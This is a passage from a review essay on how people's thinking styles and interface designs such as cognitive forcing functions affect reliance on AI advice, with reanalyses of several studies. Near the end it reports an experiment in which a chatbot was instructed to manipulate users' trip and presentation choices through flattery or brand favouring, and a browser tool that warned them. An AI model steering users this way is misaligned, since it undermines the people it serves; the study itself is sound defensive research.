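chance of choosing specific reasons = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*b*))

if the two explanations are otherwise equal. (The 2 is there because general reasons reduce an explanation's appeal by as much as specific reasons increase it.) A person one standard deviation below the average would choose the specific reasons about 64% of the time, an average person 79%, and a person one standard deviation above the average 89%.

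This is a substantial difference, but all three people lean the same way. The paper estimates that low scorers also lean towards specific reasons in every other loan case. The type of decision mattered more, since for advertisements people preferred general reasons, and CRT scores made no reliable difference there. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of the CRT and note that asking respondents to choose for someone else may have weakened the link between their scores and their choices.

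### What people rated highly

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared more kinds of explanation and measured style with the General Decision-Making Style scale. Each of 698 people in the United States read one of six short scenarios. In one, a bank refuses a loan; in the others, software makes a favourable or unfavourable medical diagnosis or film recommendation, or predicts a late arrival by car. Everyone then ranked the same six types of explanation, shown here for the loan:

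| Type | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the factors that led to the refusal |
| Counterfactual | What income would have secured the loan |
| Contrast with another person | How someone who got the loan differed from the applicant |
| Contrast with the past | What has changed since the applicant last got a loan |
| Similar case, few reasons | Another refused applicant who shared the main factor |
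| Similar case, all reasons | Another refused applicant, with all the factors they shared |

Overall, people ranked complete explanations highest for detail, clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness, and liked them best. For the refused loan, however, people most often favoured the counterfactual explanation and the contrast with a successful applicant, presumably because both suggest what to do next.

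Participants also rated their motivation, opportunity and ability to engage with the decision. The first two are the conditions for deliberation in the MODE model. People with a more rational style gave slightly higher ratings on all three. In the standardized paths, a rational style score one standard deviation higher went with ratings that were 0.07 standard deviations higher for motivation, 0.12 for opportunity and 0.07 for ability. For someone in the middle of a group of 100, that would mean moving up about three places in motivation or ability and about five in opportunity.

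The best predictor of people's rankings was how much an explanation helped them understand the decision. This had no significant connection with their decision-making style, age or education. Oddly, Ahn and Alikhani still conclude by recommending explanations tailored to people's cognitive traits. Their findings, like those of Ramon and colleagues, give much stronger support to tailoring explanations to the situation.

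The study also can't show who seeks or checks explanations. Participants rated written scenarios without making any decisions, and they saw every explanation whether they wanted it or not. The researchers collected the ratings between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when few people had ever asked an AI to explain itself.

### Who asks?

Mei and colleagues recruited 810 volunteers from 69 countries through a website that offered to tell them their decision-making style. Each volunteer judged ten statements about food, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. They could answer at once or click to see ChatGPT's verdict. After seeing the verdict, they could answer or click again for its explanation. The verdicts were right for six statements and wrong for four, and the instructions warned that the AI might be inaccurate.

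On average, people looked at the verdict for 30% of the statements and at the explanation for 23%. People who scored high on buck-passing looked at the verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. Vigilance and hypervigilance made no reliable difference. Once the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the effect of buck-passing fell slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

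Even if the effect is real, it is small. On the adjusted estimate, going from the lowest possible buck-passing score to the highest would multiply the odds of asking for a verdict by about 1.8. The odds differed by about the same factor between people who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average and those who rated it as above average.

None of the three styles reliably predicted whether people opened the explanations. Buck-passers were somewhat keener to get an answer from the AI, but there is no good evidence that they were more or less keen to see its explanations. In one of the Wharton experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less. Both results suggest that enjoying thinking may lead people to do without the AI, and a person who never sees its answer has no reason to ask for an explanation.

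*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a study of students, gives more support to the idea that thinking style affects the use of explanations. The students used a tutoring program that teaches a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable in which no two classes clash. The program gives hints based on what each student has been doing, and a button lets the student ask why a hint appeared. Of 30 students who received hints and had the button, 24 used it at least once. Some then read several pages about how the program had classified them.

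### Who examines the explanation?

An eye tracker recorded how long those students looked at the explanations. Among the 24 who opened them, viewing time averaged 38.5 seconds per hint and ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Students with a low need for cognition engaged less with the explanations than students with a high need for cognition. This fits the theory well, but 24 students are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

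Mei and colleagues' much larger sample gives a better estimate of how large these differences are. People who opened an explanation took 14.3 seconds on average to answer. They took 0.53 seconds longer for each extra point on the 12-point vigilance scale, and 0.40 seconds less for each extra point on the 12-point buck-passing scale. A difference of one standard deviation on either scale corresponds to about 1.2 seconds. People who thought they knew less than average about nutrition took 4.2 seconds longer than those who thought they knew more than average.

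Mei and colleagues interpret the extra time as closer scrutiny. That may be right, but the time was measured until people answered, so it also included hesitation. Closer scrutiny should also have helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but there is little sign that it did. People high in buck-passing judged 68% of the statements correctly and people low in it 71%, a difference that was not significant. Seeing the AI's verdict mattered far more. When the AI was wrong, people who had looked at its verdict were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who hadn't. Some of that gap probably arose because people asked for help with the statements they found hardest.

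Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested need for cognition. They asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications, some without help, some with an AI's prediction, and some with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants earned a small bonus for each right decision. The researchers split them into high and low groups at the middle score on a six-item need for cognition scale.

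People with a low need for cognition and people with a high need both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the AI's explanation second, and its prediction and accompanying figures last. The researchers had expected the low group to pay more attention to the prediction than to the explanation, and the high group to do the reverse. The groups also found the task about equally hard and did not differ in accuracy (p = 0.78).

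Despite this null result, a small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least on this task. If people in the low group got half of their decisions right, the 95% range calculated from the paper's figures would put people in the high group between 46% and 56%. Dividing people at the middle score made a difference harder to find, because it treats someone just above the middle like someone at the top. The rankings also show what people said mattered to them, which may not be what they looked at.

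Findings have differed even within the same setting, as in two studies of music recommendations by Martijn Millecamp and colleagues that Cau and Spano describe. In the first, from 2019, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they made, and people with a high need less confident. In the second, from 2020, need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. Users had to open the explanations in the first study, but the explanations were always visible in the second.

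Cau and Spano suspected that need for cognition matters mainly when people have to open an explanation themselves or commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The tutoring study fits this pattern, since its students had to click a button. So do some experiments that force people to think before they see the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no effect of need for cognition in their mazes, where the explanation was already on the screen. A 2022 nutrition experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina is an exception. It showed people an explanation without a recommendation, and those with a high need for cognition learned more from it. The pattern makes sense, because people's preferences can affect the outcome more when they decide what to open. However, Cau and Spano inferred it from a few quite different studies.

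### How much does thinking style predict?

In the studies of automated decisions and AI advice compared below, people described as "high" or "low" in a thinking style scored at least one standard deviation above or below the average, except in Cau and Spano's study.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Behaviour | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramon and colleagues | 960 (second study) | CRT | Preferring specific reasons for loan decisions | 64% at one standard deviation below average, 89% at one above (refused mortgages; smaller in other cases) |
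| Ahn and Alikhani | 698 | Rational style | Feeling motivated and able to engage, with the opportunity to do so | Paths of 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Mei and colleagues | 810 | Buck-passing | Asking for the AI's verdict | 33% of statements (high) and 25% (low) |
| Mei and colleagues | 810 | All three styles | Asking for its explanation | No reliable difference |
| Mei and colleagues | 548 who opened an explanation | Vigilance and buck-passing | Time spent on the explanation | 1.2 seconds per standard deviation |
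| *Toward Personalized XAI* | 30 | Need for cognition | Looking at the explanation | Less at low scores |
| Cau and Spano | 288 | Need for cognition | Ranking the explanation's importance; accuracy | No difference |

Thinking style predicts preferences best, and its largest effect is on which of two explanations people would choose for somebody else. When people had real control over what they saw, the effects were small. In Mei and colleagues' study, the three styles together accounted for 0.6% of the variation in whether people asked for a verdict. A model that also included age, education, knowledge and opinion of AI accounted for 2.3% of the variation in reading time.

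Mei and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over thousands of decisions. If buck-passers ask an unreliable AI for a verdict on a third of questions and other people ask on a quarter, the buck-passers will see more of its errors. This is a reason to worry about buck-passers as a group, but it doesn't help much to predict what any one of them will do with the next explanation.

The studies also provide very little evidence of how well people with different thinking styles examine explanations. They recorded how long people looked at an explanation, how important they said it was, and whether their final decisions were right. None of them planted an error in an explanation and compared how often people with different styles noticed it. Park and colleagues planted errors but didn't measure thinking style. Reflective people may be much better at spotting a bad explanation in the few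 seconds that everyone spends on it.

### Should designers tailor explanations to thinking style?

Tailoring explanations to people's thinking styles is appealing for several reasons. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) predicted that people with a rational style would like explanations they could explore, while a first view would be enough for people with an intuitive style. Ahn and Alikhani say it is unrealistic to expect people who usually ignore explanations to engage with more demanding ones. Mei and colleagues worry that extra demands would stress buck-passers, who already tend to find decisions stressful.

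The most encouraging experiment, reported in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), used the same tutoring program. The participants were students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness, a personality trait that involves self-control and planning. In the earlier study, students low in need for cognition had tended to neglect the explanations, and students low in conscientiousness had learned more with explanations than without them. Students low in both therefore seemed likely to neglect explanations that could help them learn.

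For 20 of the students analysed, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If they tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message told them why it was worth reading and asked whether they were sure. The researchers chose 27 seconds because it was the median time students with a high need for cognition had spent on the explanations. The other 16 students used the original version with the button.

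Students with the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for students with the original version. Fourteen of the 20 students with the new version went on to further pages, as did three of the 16 with the original. Bahel and colleagues report that students with the new version also learned more and felt they understood the hints better.

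Most of the difference came from getting students to see the explanation at all. Students who received the first page automatically looked at it for about 12 seconds per hint, and the few who opened it by choice looked for about 13. Interest also faded, with students mostly looking for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times the page appeared, but for 5 seconds or less by the fourth to sixth time. Two students with the original version spent exceptionally long on the later pages but learned very little.

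Bahel and colleagues call this personalization, although everyone in the experiment had the same low scores. The experiment showed that the new version was better than the old one for these students, but it might have been just as good for everyone, in which case the program would not need to test anyone's personality.

For tailoring to be worthwhile, different people must do best with different explanations. An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose half of a program's users are reflective and half are not, and that two versions of an explanation help them catch these shares of the program's errors:

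| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective users | 60% | 50% |
| Unreflective users | 40% | 45% |

If everyone gets version A, users catch 50% of the errors on average. If each group gets its better version, they catch (60 + 45) / 2 = 52.5%. That gain of 2.5 points assumes that the program knows who is reflective. Suppose the CRT picks out the right people but the designer uses a need for cognition questionnaire, because users won't put up with puzzles. With a correlation of 0.22 between the two, about 43% of users would get the wrong version. Each of them would do 7.5 points worse on average, so the overall figure would be

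52.5 − 0.43 × 7.5 ≈ 49.3%

which is slightly worse than giving everyone version A. Better measurement or a bigger difference between the versions would change the answer, but nobody has yet shown a difference of this kind for a thinking style in people's decisions with an AI. Ramon and colleagues' low scorers wanted the same specific reasons as the high scorers, only less strongly. Cau and Spano's two groups ranked the explanations alike.

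The tutoring research contains one case where people needed different things. In the earlier study, students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations than without them, while students high in conscientiousness learned less. But conscientiousness isn't a thinking style, and the comparison is based on 47 students, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

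People's knowledge and current task seem to be better grounds for tailoring explanations than their thinking style. Bahel and colleagues cite a study of software for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. In another study they cite, explanations of an AI's suggestions in a game helped only the weaker players. A program can often find out a user's role or experience by asking one plain question, and no question is needed to establish whether it is explaining an advertisement or a refused loan.

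Designers could also let people choose, for instance by offering a short explanation with more detail on request. Ahn and Alikhani recommend options like this, and their participants' comments support the idea, since some disliked any comparison with others while some found it helpful to hear about people like themselves. Choice works well for matters of taste like these but less well for getting people to check an answer, because those who most need the explanation may never ask for it. For them, Bahel and colleagues' results support showing the first page automatically, and doing so for everyone would be simpler.

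## Can the design of an interface make people deliberate?

Opening an explanation automatically, as the tutoring program did, doesn't ensure that people keep reading it. Designers who want people to think about an AI's answer can also add a step that people have to complete before they accept it. Such a step, called a cognitive forcing function, interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, for instance by asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

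### A checklist for doctors

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses seem to result from using the facts poorly rather than not knowing them. In 2003 the physician Pat Croskerry described forcing strategies for clinical decisions. Forcing functions include a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Medical schools can also teach doctors about bias in advance, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that steps taken at the time of the decision do more to improve diagnosis.

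A randomized trial gives less reason for optimism. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested SLOW, a checklist that has doctors consider whether they are sure, whether anything is missing, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students solved ten short cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. In one, a patient with a hidden infection could easily be mistaken for someone seeking drugs. Participants who had to complete the checklist after each case got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 for those who did not (p = 0.49).

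The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 cases better, which excludes the 10% improvement the researchers had hoped for. However, about three-quarters of the people they recruited quit early or gave unusable answers. Only 76 remained, so the trial isn't conclusive.

The checklist may also have failed to make anyone deliberate. Those who used it took about 25 minutes over the cases and the others about 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some people just clicked through it. The checklist seemed more useful in separate interviews, where 20 doctors and students talked through the cases aloud. Many who used it went back and reconsidered what kind of problem they had. But the researchers acknowledge that putting reasoning into words may require Type 2 processing, so the interviews may have prompted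 deliberation that the checklist alone did not.

### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

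When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so an attentive person could notice the mistake if, for example, the photograph showed chicken and rice but the list didn't include rice.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The explanation gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each of four replacements, and one version also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation but delayed it:

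- **Ask:** people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** people chose a swap by themselves, then saw the advice and could change their choice.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

Each person worked through two blocks of meals, each with a different design. Buçinca and colleagues compared the three forcing designs together with the two ordinary ones and with people who had no AI:

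| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance on the AI's advice about which ingredient to choose. Other mistakes stayed about as common, so people who stopped following the wrong advice mostly found the right answer. But people who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had never seen the advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

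### Why did overall accuracy stay the same?

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, yet overall accuracy was almost the same with and without it. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so if *r* is accuracy when the advice was right and *w* is accuracy when it was wrong,

overall accuracy = 0.75*r* + 0.25*w*

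Putting in the figures for choosing the ingredient gives

ordinary explanations: *r* = (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 72%
forcing: *r* = (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

Forcing therefore seems to have lowered people's scores by about five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing reduced reliance on right advice in this experiment. But the five-point estimate comes from rounded averages, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

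If forcing had simply made people ignore the AI more often, the loss would probably have been larger. By the same method, people without an AI got about 40% right on the meals where the AI would have been right. Suppose people using the forcing designs made 46% of their choices as if they had no AI, and the rest as if they had ordinary explanations. Their accuracy would then have been

AI wrong: 0.46 × 49% + 0.54 × 8% ≈ 27%
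AI right: 0.46 × 40% + 0.54 × 72% ≈ 57%

The result for wrong advice matches what happened, but the result for right advice is ten points too low. People apparently became better at telling right advice from wrong, as one would expect if forcing made them think.

Dual-process theory may explain what changed, though the experiment did not measure thinking. In Pennycook and colleagues' model, people deliberate when two intuitive answers conflict. Someone who has already chosen the rice and then sees the AI suggest replacing the chicken would easily notice the conflict. Waiting could work similarly if people form their own answer in the meantime, as Buçinca and colleagues expected.

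Showing the AI's advice only on request is different, because a person who never clicks the button has no advice to compare with their own answer. Any benefit could come from people seeing less of the advice rather than scrutinizing it more closely.

Even so, participants could have done well without deliberating. Someone who copied the AI's ingredient every time would have scored 75%, far above any group's average. Forcing helped people catch errors, but it didn't help them make the best use of an AI that was usually right.

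### Do people who enjoy thinking benefit more?

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already like to think. They split participants at the median score on a four-item need for cognition questionnaire and analysed each half separately. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

| | High need: ordinary | High need: forcing | Low need: ordinary | Low need: forcing |
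|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

The paper concludes that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. For the whole decision, the improvement was statistically significant only in the high group. But both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at identifying the ingredient, the part of the task where the AI made its mistakes.

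The researchers also report no test of whether the two groups' gains differed. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ, because the results can fall just on either side of the threshold. For the whole decision, the high group gained nine points and the low group three. Treating the four averages as independent, the paper's standard errors put the uncertainty in that six-point gap at about

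√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

The gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, short of the roughly two that researchers usually require. For the ingredient, the gap in gains is four points, with a standard error of about eight. People who enjoy thinking may benefit more, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on adapting AI help to the individual, still cites the larger benefit as a finding.

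The table also shows that when the interface gave the AI's answer immediately with an ordinary explanation, people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) followed the AI's wrong ingredient much more often than people with a low need. The low group still didn't do better, because they made more mistakes of their own (38% compared with 16%). Perhaps they paid less attention to the whole task, including the advice.

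### Do people dislike being made to think?

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, show a weaker pattern:

| | Ordinary explanations | Forcing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
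| Found the task difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

The claim about dislike rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted the AI less, and were less keen to use it again, tended to do better when it was wrong. Forcing may have irritated them into thinking harder. But noticing the AI's errors could also have caused the low ratings, since anyone who catches an AI making mistakes has a good reason to trust it less.

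Oddly, people who said they enjoyed thinking liked the system less with forcing. On average, they rated their wish to use it frequently at 3.44 with forcing and 3.75 without, while ratings from people with a low need for cognition didn't differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this second group might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. This is speculative, since it relies on the same separate analyses of the two groups.

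Outside an experiment, people can stop using a system they find tiresome. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects that doctors and lawyers may tolerate a system that demands effort, but that people usually abandon consumer products that do. That seems likely, but Buçinca and colleagues' participants had no easier tool to switch to, so their ratings can't confirm it.

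### Forcing people to think about a text

Using a chatbot's text is more complicated than choosing an ingredient, because a person can accept part of the text, edit it or combine it with their own. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to write answers to questions about topics such as maternity leave and business travel. The employees had a company document and an answer suggested by a language model. Half of the suggestions were hallucinations, which sounded relevant but had no basis in the document.

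The researchers tried three forcing functions, each with a different group. One group had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, another had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task, and the third saw highlighting on passages that resembled the AI's answer. Everyone completed eight tasks, four of them with a forcing function.

Hallucinations lowered the quality of people's answers from 5.8 to 4.3 on average, judged on six yes-or-no questions, and forcing did not significantly reduce that drop. But there was little overreliance to prevent, since people used the AI's text in 92% of tasks when it was right and only 13% when it was hallucinated. They had been told to verify the AI's answer against the document, which was on the same screen. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The highlighting may have been faulty too, since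 one participant complained that it nearly always missed the part of the document with the answer.

Some people who first wrote a correct answer of their own still added the AI's wrong text to it, even when the two conflicted. One answer told an employee that they could pay for a hotel on a personal trip with the company credit card, and then said to use a personal card. People can't make this mistake when they have to choose a single option, as in the meal task.

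Forcing might also lead people to use the AI's text more on later tasks. On tasks without a forcing step, people who had to write their own answer first on other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that they were making up for the extra effort. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so whether forcing has this effect still needs to be tested.

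Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing people to examine an AI's plan, the proposed steps that many AI tools now show before they produce a long piece of work. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and these errors carried over into the drafts.

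One group had to choose a step in each plan and identify the assumption behind it. A second group had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if that step changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted a faulty plan or draft.

Overreliance was lowest in the group prompted to examine assumptions and highest in the group prompted to consider what might change. Only these two groups differed significantly. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions prompt the most effective at reducing overreliance, but it did not do significantly better than no prompt.

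A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main result. The assumptions group had the lowest accuracy in this analysis, and its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group (p = 0.002). The ranking of the four groups is exactly the reverse of that in the raw data. The difference between tasks is also reversed, with people less accurate on faulty plans in the raw data but more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis.

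The reversal may have occurred because the adjusted analysis was mistakenly set up to predict inaccurate feedback. If so, the analysis would be good evidence that examining assumptions works better than no prompt. The paper doesn't discuss the reversal, and the benefit remains uncertain until someone checks the data.

It is also unclear whether any benefit came from thinking. A language model had written possible assumptions for people to choose from, so the prompt gave them information about the plan as well as a reason to examine it. The what-if prompt used a fixed template and gave no such information.

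In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud as they used the prompts. Both prompts often led them to return to steps they had skipped and to the source material. One person noticed that a plan relied on information missing from the material supplied. This is fairly direct evidence of deliberation, though it comes from very few people, who were also talking to a researcher.

Participants in the main experiment found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, so the ratings don't suggest that people always dislike extra effort. However, the combination did not reduce overreliance significantly more than the other conditions did.

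### Changing the explanation instead

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes decision support built around hypotheses instead. In the meal task, forcing gave people a reason to compare their own answer with the AI's. But someone who had chosen to replace the rice would learn how much carbohydrate the AI's swap would save, and nothing about replacing rice.

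Designers can also leave gaps in an explanation for people to fill. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution and gave no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). If the effort of filling the gaps had helped, partial explanations should have worked best. The result fits the maze experiments better, since a complete solution is usually easier to check than a partial one.

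Phrasing an explanation as a question looks more promising. In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, people judged logic more accurately when an AI put its assessment as a question than when it gave an ordinary explanation or no feedback. A question can direct people to the weak point in an argument without telling them whether the argument is sound.

### When the mistake is hard to see

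Forcing has also failed in a setting where mistakes could be serious. Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of psychiatric violence with advice from a biased AI. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize the results, none of the designs reduced the bias the AI introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This somewhat supports the idea that forcing helps such people less, although here it didn't help overall.

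Bias may be especially hard to catch by thinking about one case at a time. Suppose an AI recommends calling the police for 30% of patients from one group and 15% of otherwise similar patients from another. Each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, and forcing people to look harder at one patient doesn't give them the comparison across many patients needed to reveal the pattern.

Changing how the AI words its advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged something about the case, their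 decisions stayed unbiased. Removing the recommendation was apparently enough to prevent the bias, without adding a step for participants to complete.

A timely warning may also be as effective as forcing people to deliberate, or more so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool, with an animated dog, that monitors chatbot conversations for manipulation such as flattery or favouring a brand. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to steer some of their choices. Some people learned about manipulation beforehand, while others received a warning when the tool detected it. Half of each group also had to write a response.

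| | Choices that followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning at the time reduced compliance significantly. Adding a written response didn't produce a clear benefit, but with 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

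The plain warning also seems to have worked without making people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People who received warnings did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. They may have deliberated without reporting it, or the warning may have worked as a simple cue to be less compliant. Such a cue may be enough for a designer who wants to protect users.

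### When is an interruption worth it?

Forcing an extra step seems to help when people would otherwise rely too much on the AI and the step leads them to evidence they can recognize as contradicting it. The meal task met both conditions, since most people followed the wrong advice and the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph. The company employees already rejected most hallucinations, so there was little overreliance to correct, and people judging the risk of violence probably couldn't see the bias.

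Participants in the medical trial may have lacked the knowledge they needed, since only one solved a case that depended on how common a disease is. A checklist can't supply a statistical skill that a doctor lacks, though O'Sullivan and Schofield think their cases needed no advanced knowledge.

This account is only a hypothesis, because it came from the same results it explains, and the experiments differ in many other ways. A proper test would keep the forcing step the same and vary how visible the AI's mistakes are. *Who Does What?*, a classification of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

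How often the AI is wrong matters too. In the meal task, forcing seems to have added about 19 points of accuracy when the advice was wrong and cost about five when it was right. If these effects stayed the same with a different AI that was wrong a share *e* of the time, forcing would change overall accuracy by

19*e* − 5(1 − *e*) = 24*e* − 5 points

This is positive only when *e* is above 5/24, or about 21%. For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 3.8 points. The estimate is rough because the loss on right advice is uncertain and people might treat a better AI differently. But interrupting people at every answer becomes harder to justify as an AI becomes more accurate.

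Buçinca et al. and Ashktorab et al. both recommend using cognitive forcing selectively, for example when the AI is unsure. Just displaying the AI's uncertainty may not be enough, because people in the meal task who saw it did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and marks ten as doubtful, including three of the wrong ones. On the figures above, interrupting people at all 100 answers would reduce the number of right decisions by about 3.8, while interrupting them only at the doubtful ten would increase it by about 0.2. Interrupting people only at doubtful answers would avoid most of the losses, but the benefit would be small unless the AI flagged wrong answers much more accurately.

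## How do timing, pressure, stakes and habit change the response?

Interrupting people can change how they respond to an AI. Dual-process theory makes predictions about four other factors that may affect their response: when the AI's answer appears, how much time they have, how serious a mistake would be, and how often they have used such a tool before.

### Whose answer comes first?

An AI's answer shown with the question may replace the user's own first thought. On the default-interventionist model, people keep their first answer unless something prompts them to deliberate. If users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a disagreement should create conflict that prompts deliberation, so the theory predicts that delaying advice will reduce overreliance. But people may also use the extra thought to defend their first answer, and so reject good advice.

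Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of photographs in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants judged whether both photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard compares a traveller with a passport. An AI labelled each pair a "match" or "mismatch" and was correct for 92.5% of them. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the verdict immediately for half of the pairs of faces and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both halves. They agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

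In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, and for half of the pairs they could also ask how similar the AI had rated the faces. They asked for this score 12% of the time when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong. After asking, they were less likely than usual to follow the verdict, so asking seems to have been a sign of doubt. This fits the idea that people look further when they sense a conflict. But the score didn't make them more accurate overall.

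The last experiment had 86 participants. For some pairs they saw the verdict with the faces, and for others they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more good advice. That is true of the last experiment if one counts only the pairs for which people saw a verdict. But people who decided first saw a verdict only when they already disagreed with it, so they were bound to agree with it less often. The picture changes when all the pairs are included. These percentages come from the shares of decisions that the paper reports:

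| | Verdict shown with the faces | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Deciding first made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not.

The 37.6% has two parts. On 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake on their own and never saw the verdict, so the paper rightly doesn't count these cases as overreliance. On another 12.0%, people were right at first but switched to the AI's answer after seeing that it disagreed. People who saw the verdict with the faces would probably have made the same mistake on about 25.6% of these pairs anyway, so the AI misled them on only about 3%. On this estimate, deciding first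 made people more open to the AI's advice, both good and bad, which is the opposite of what the researchers conclude. A disagreement may be harder to ignore when it appears by itself than when it has been on the screen all along. However, each person saw only about three wrong verdicts in each condition, so the estimate is rough.

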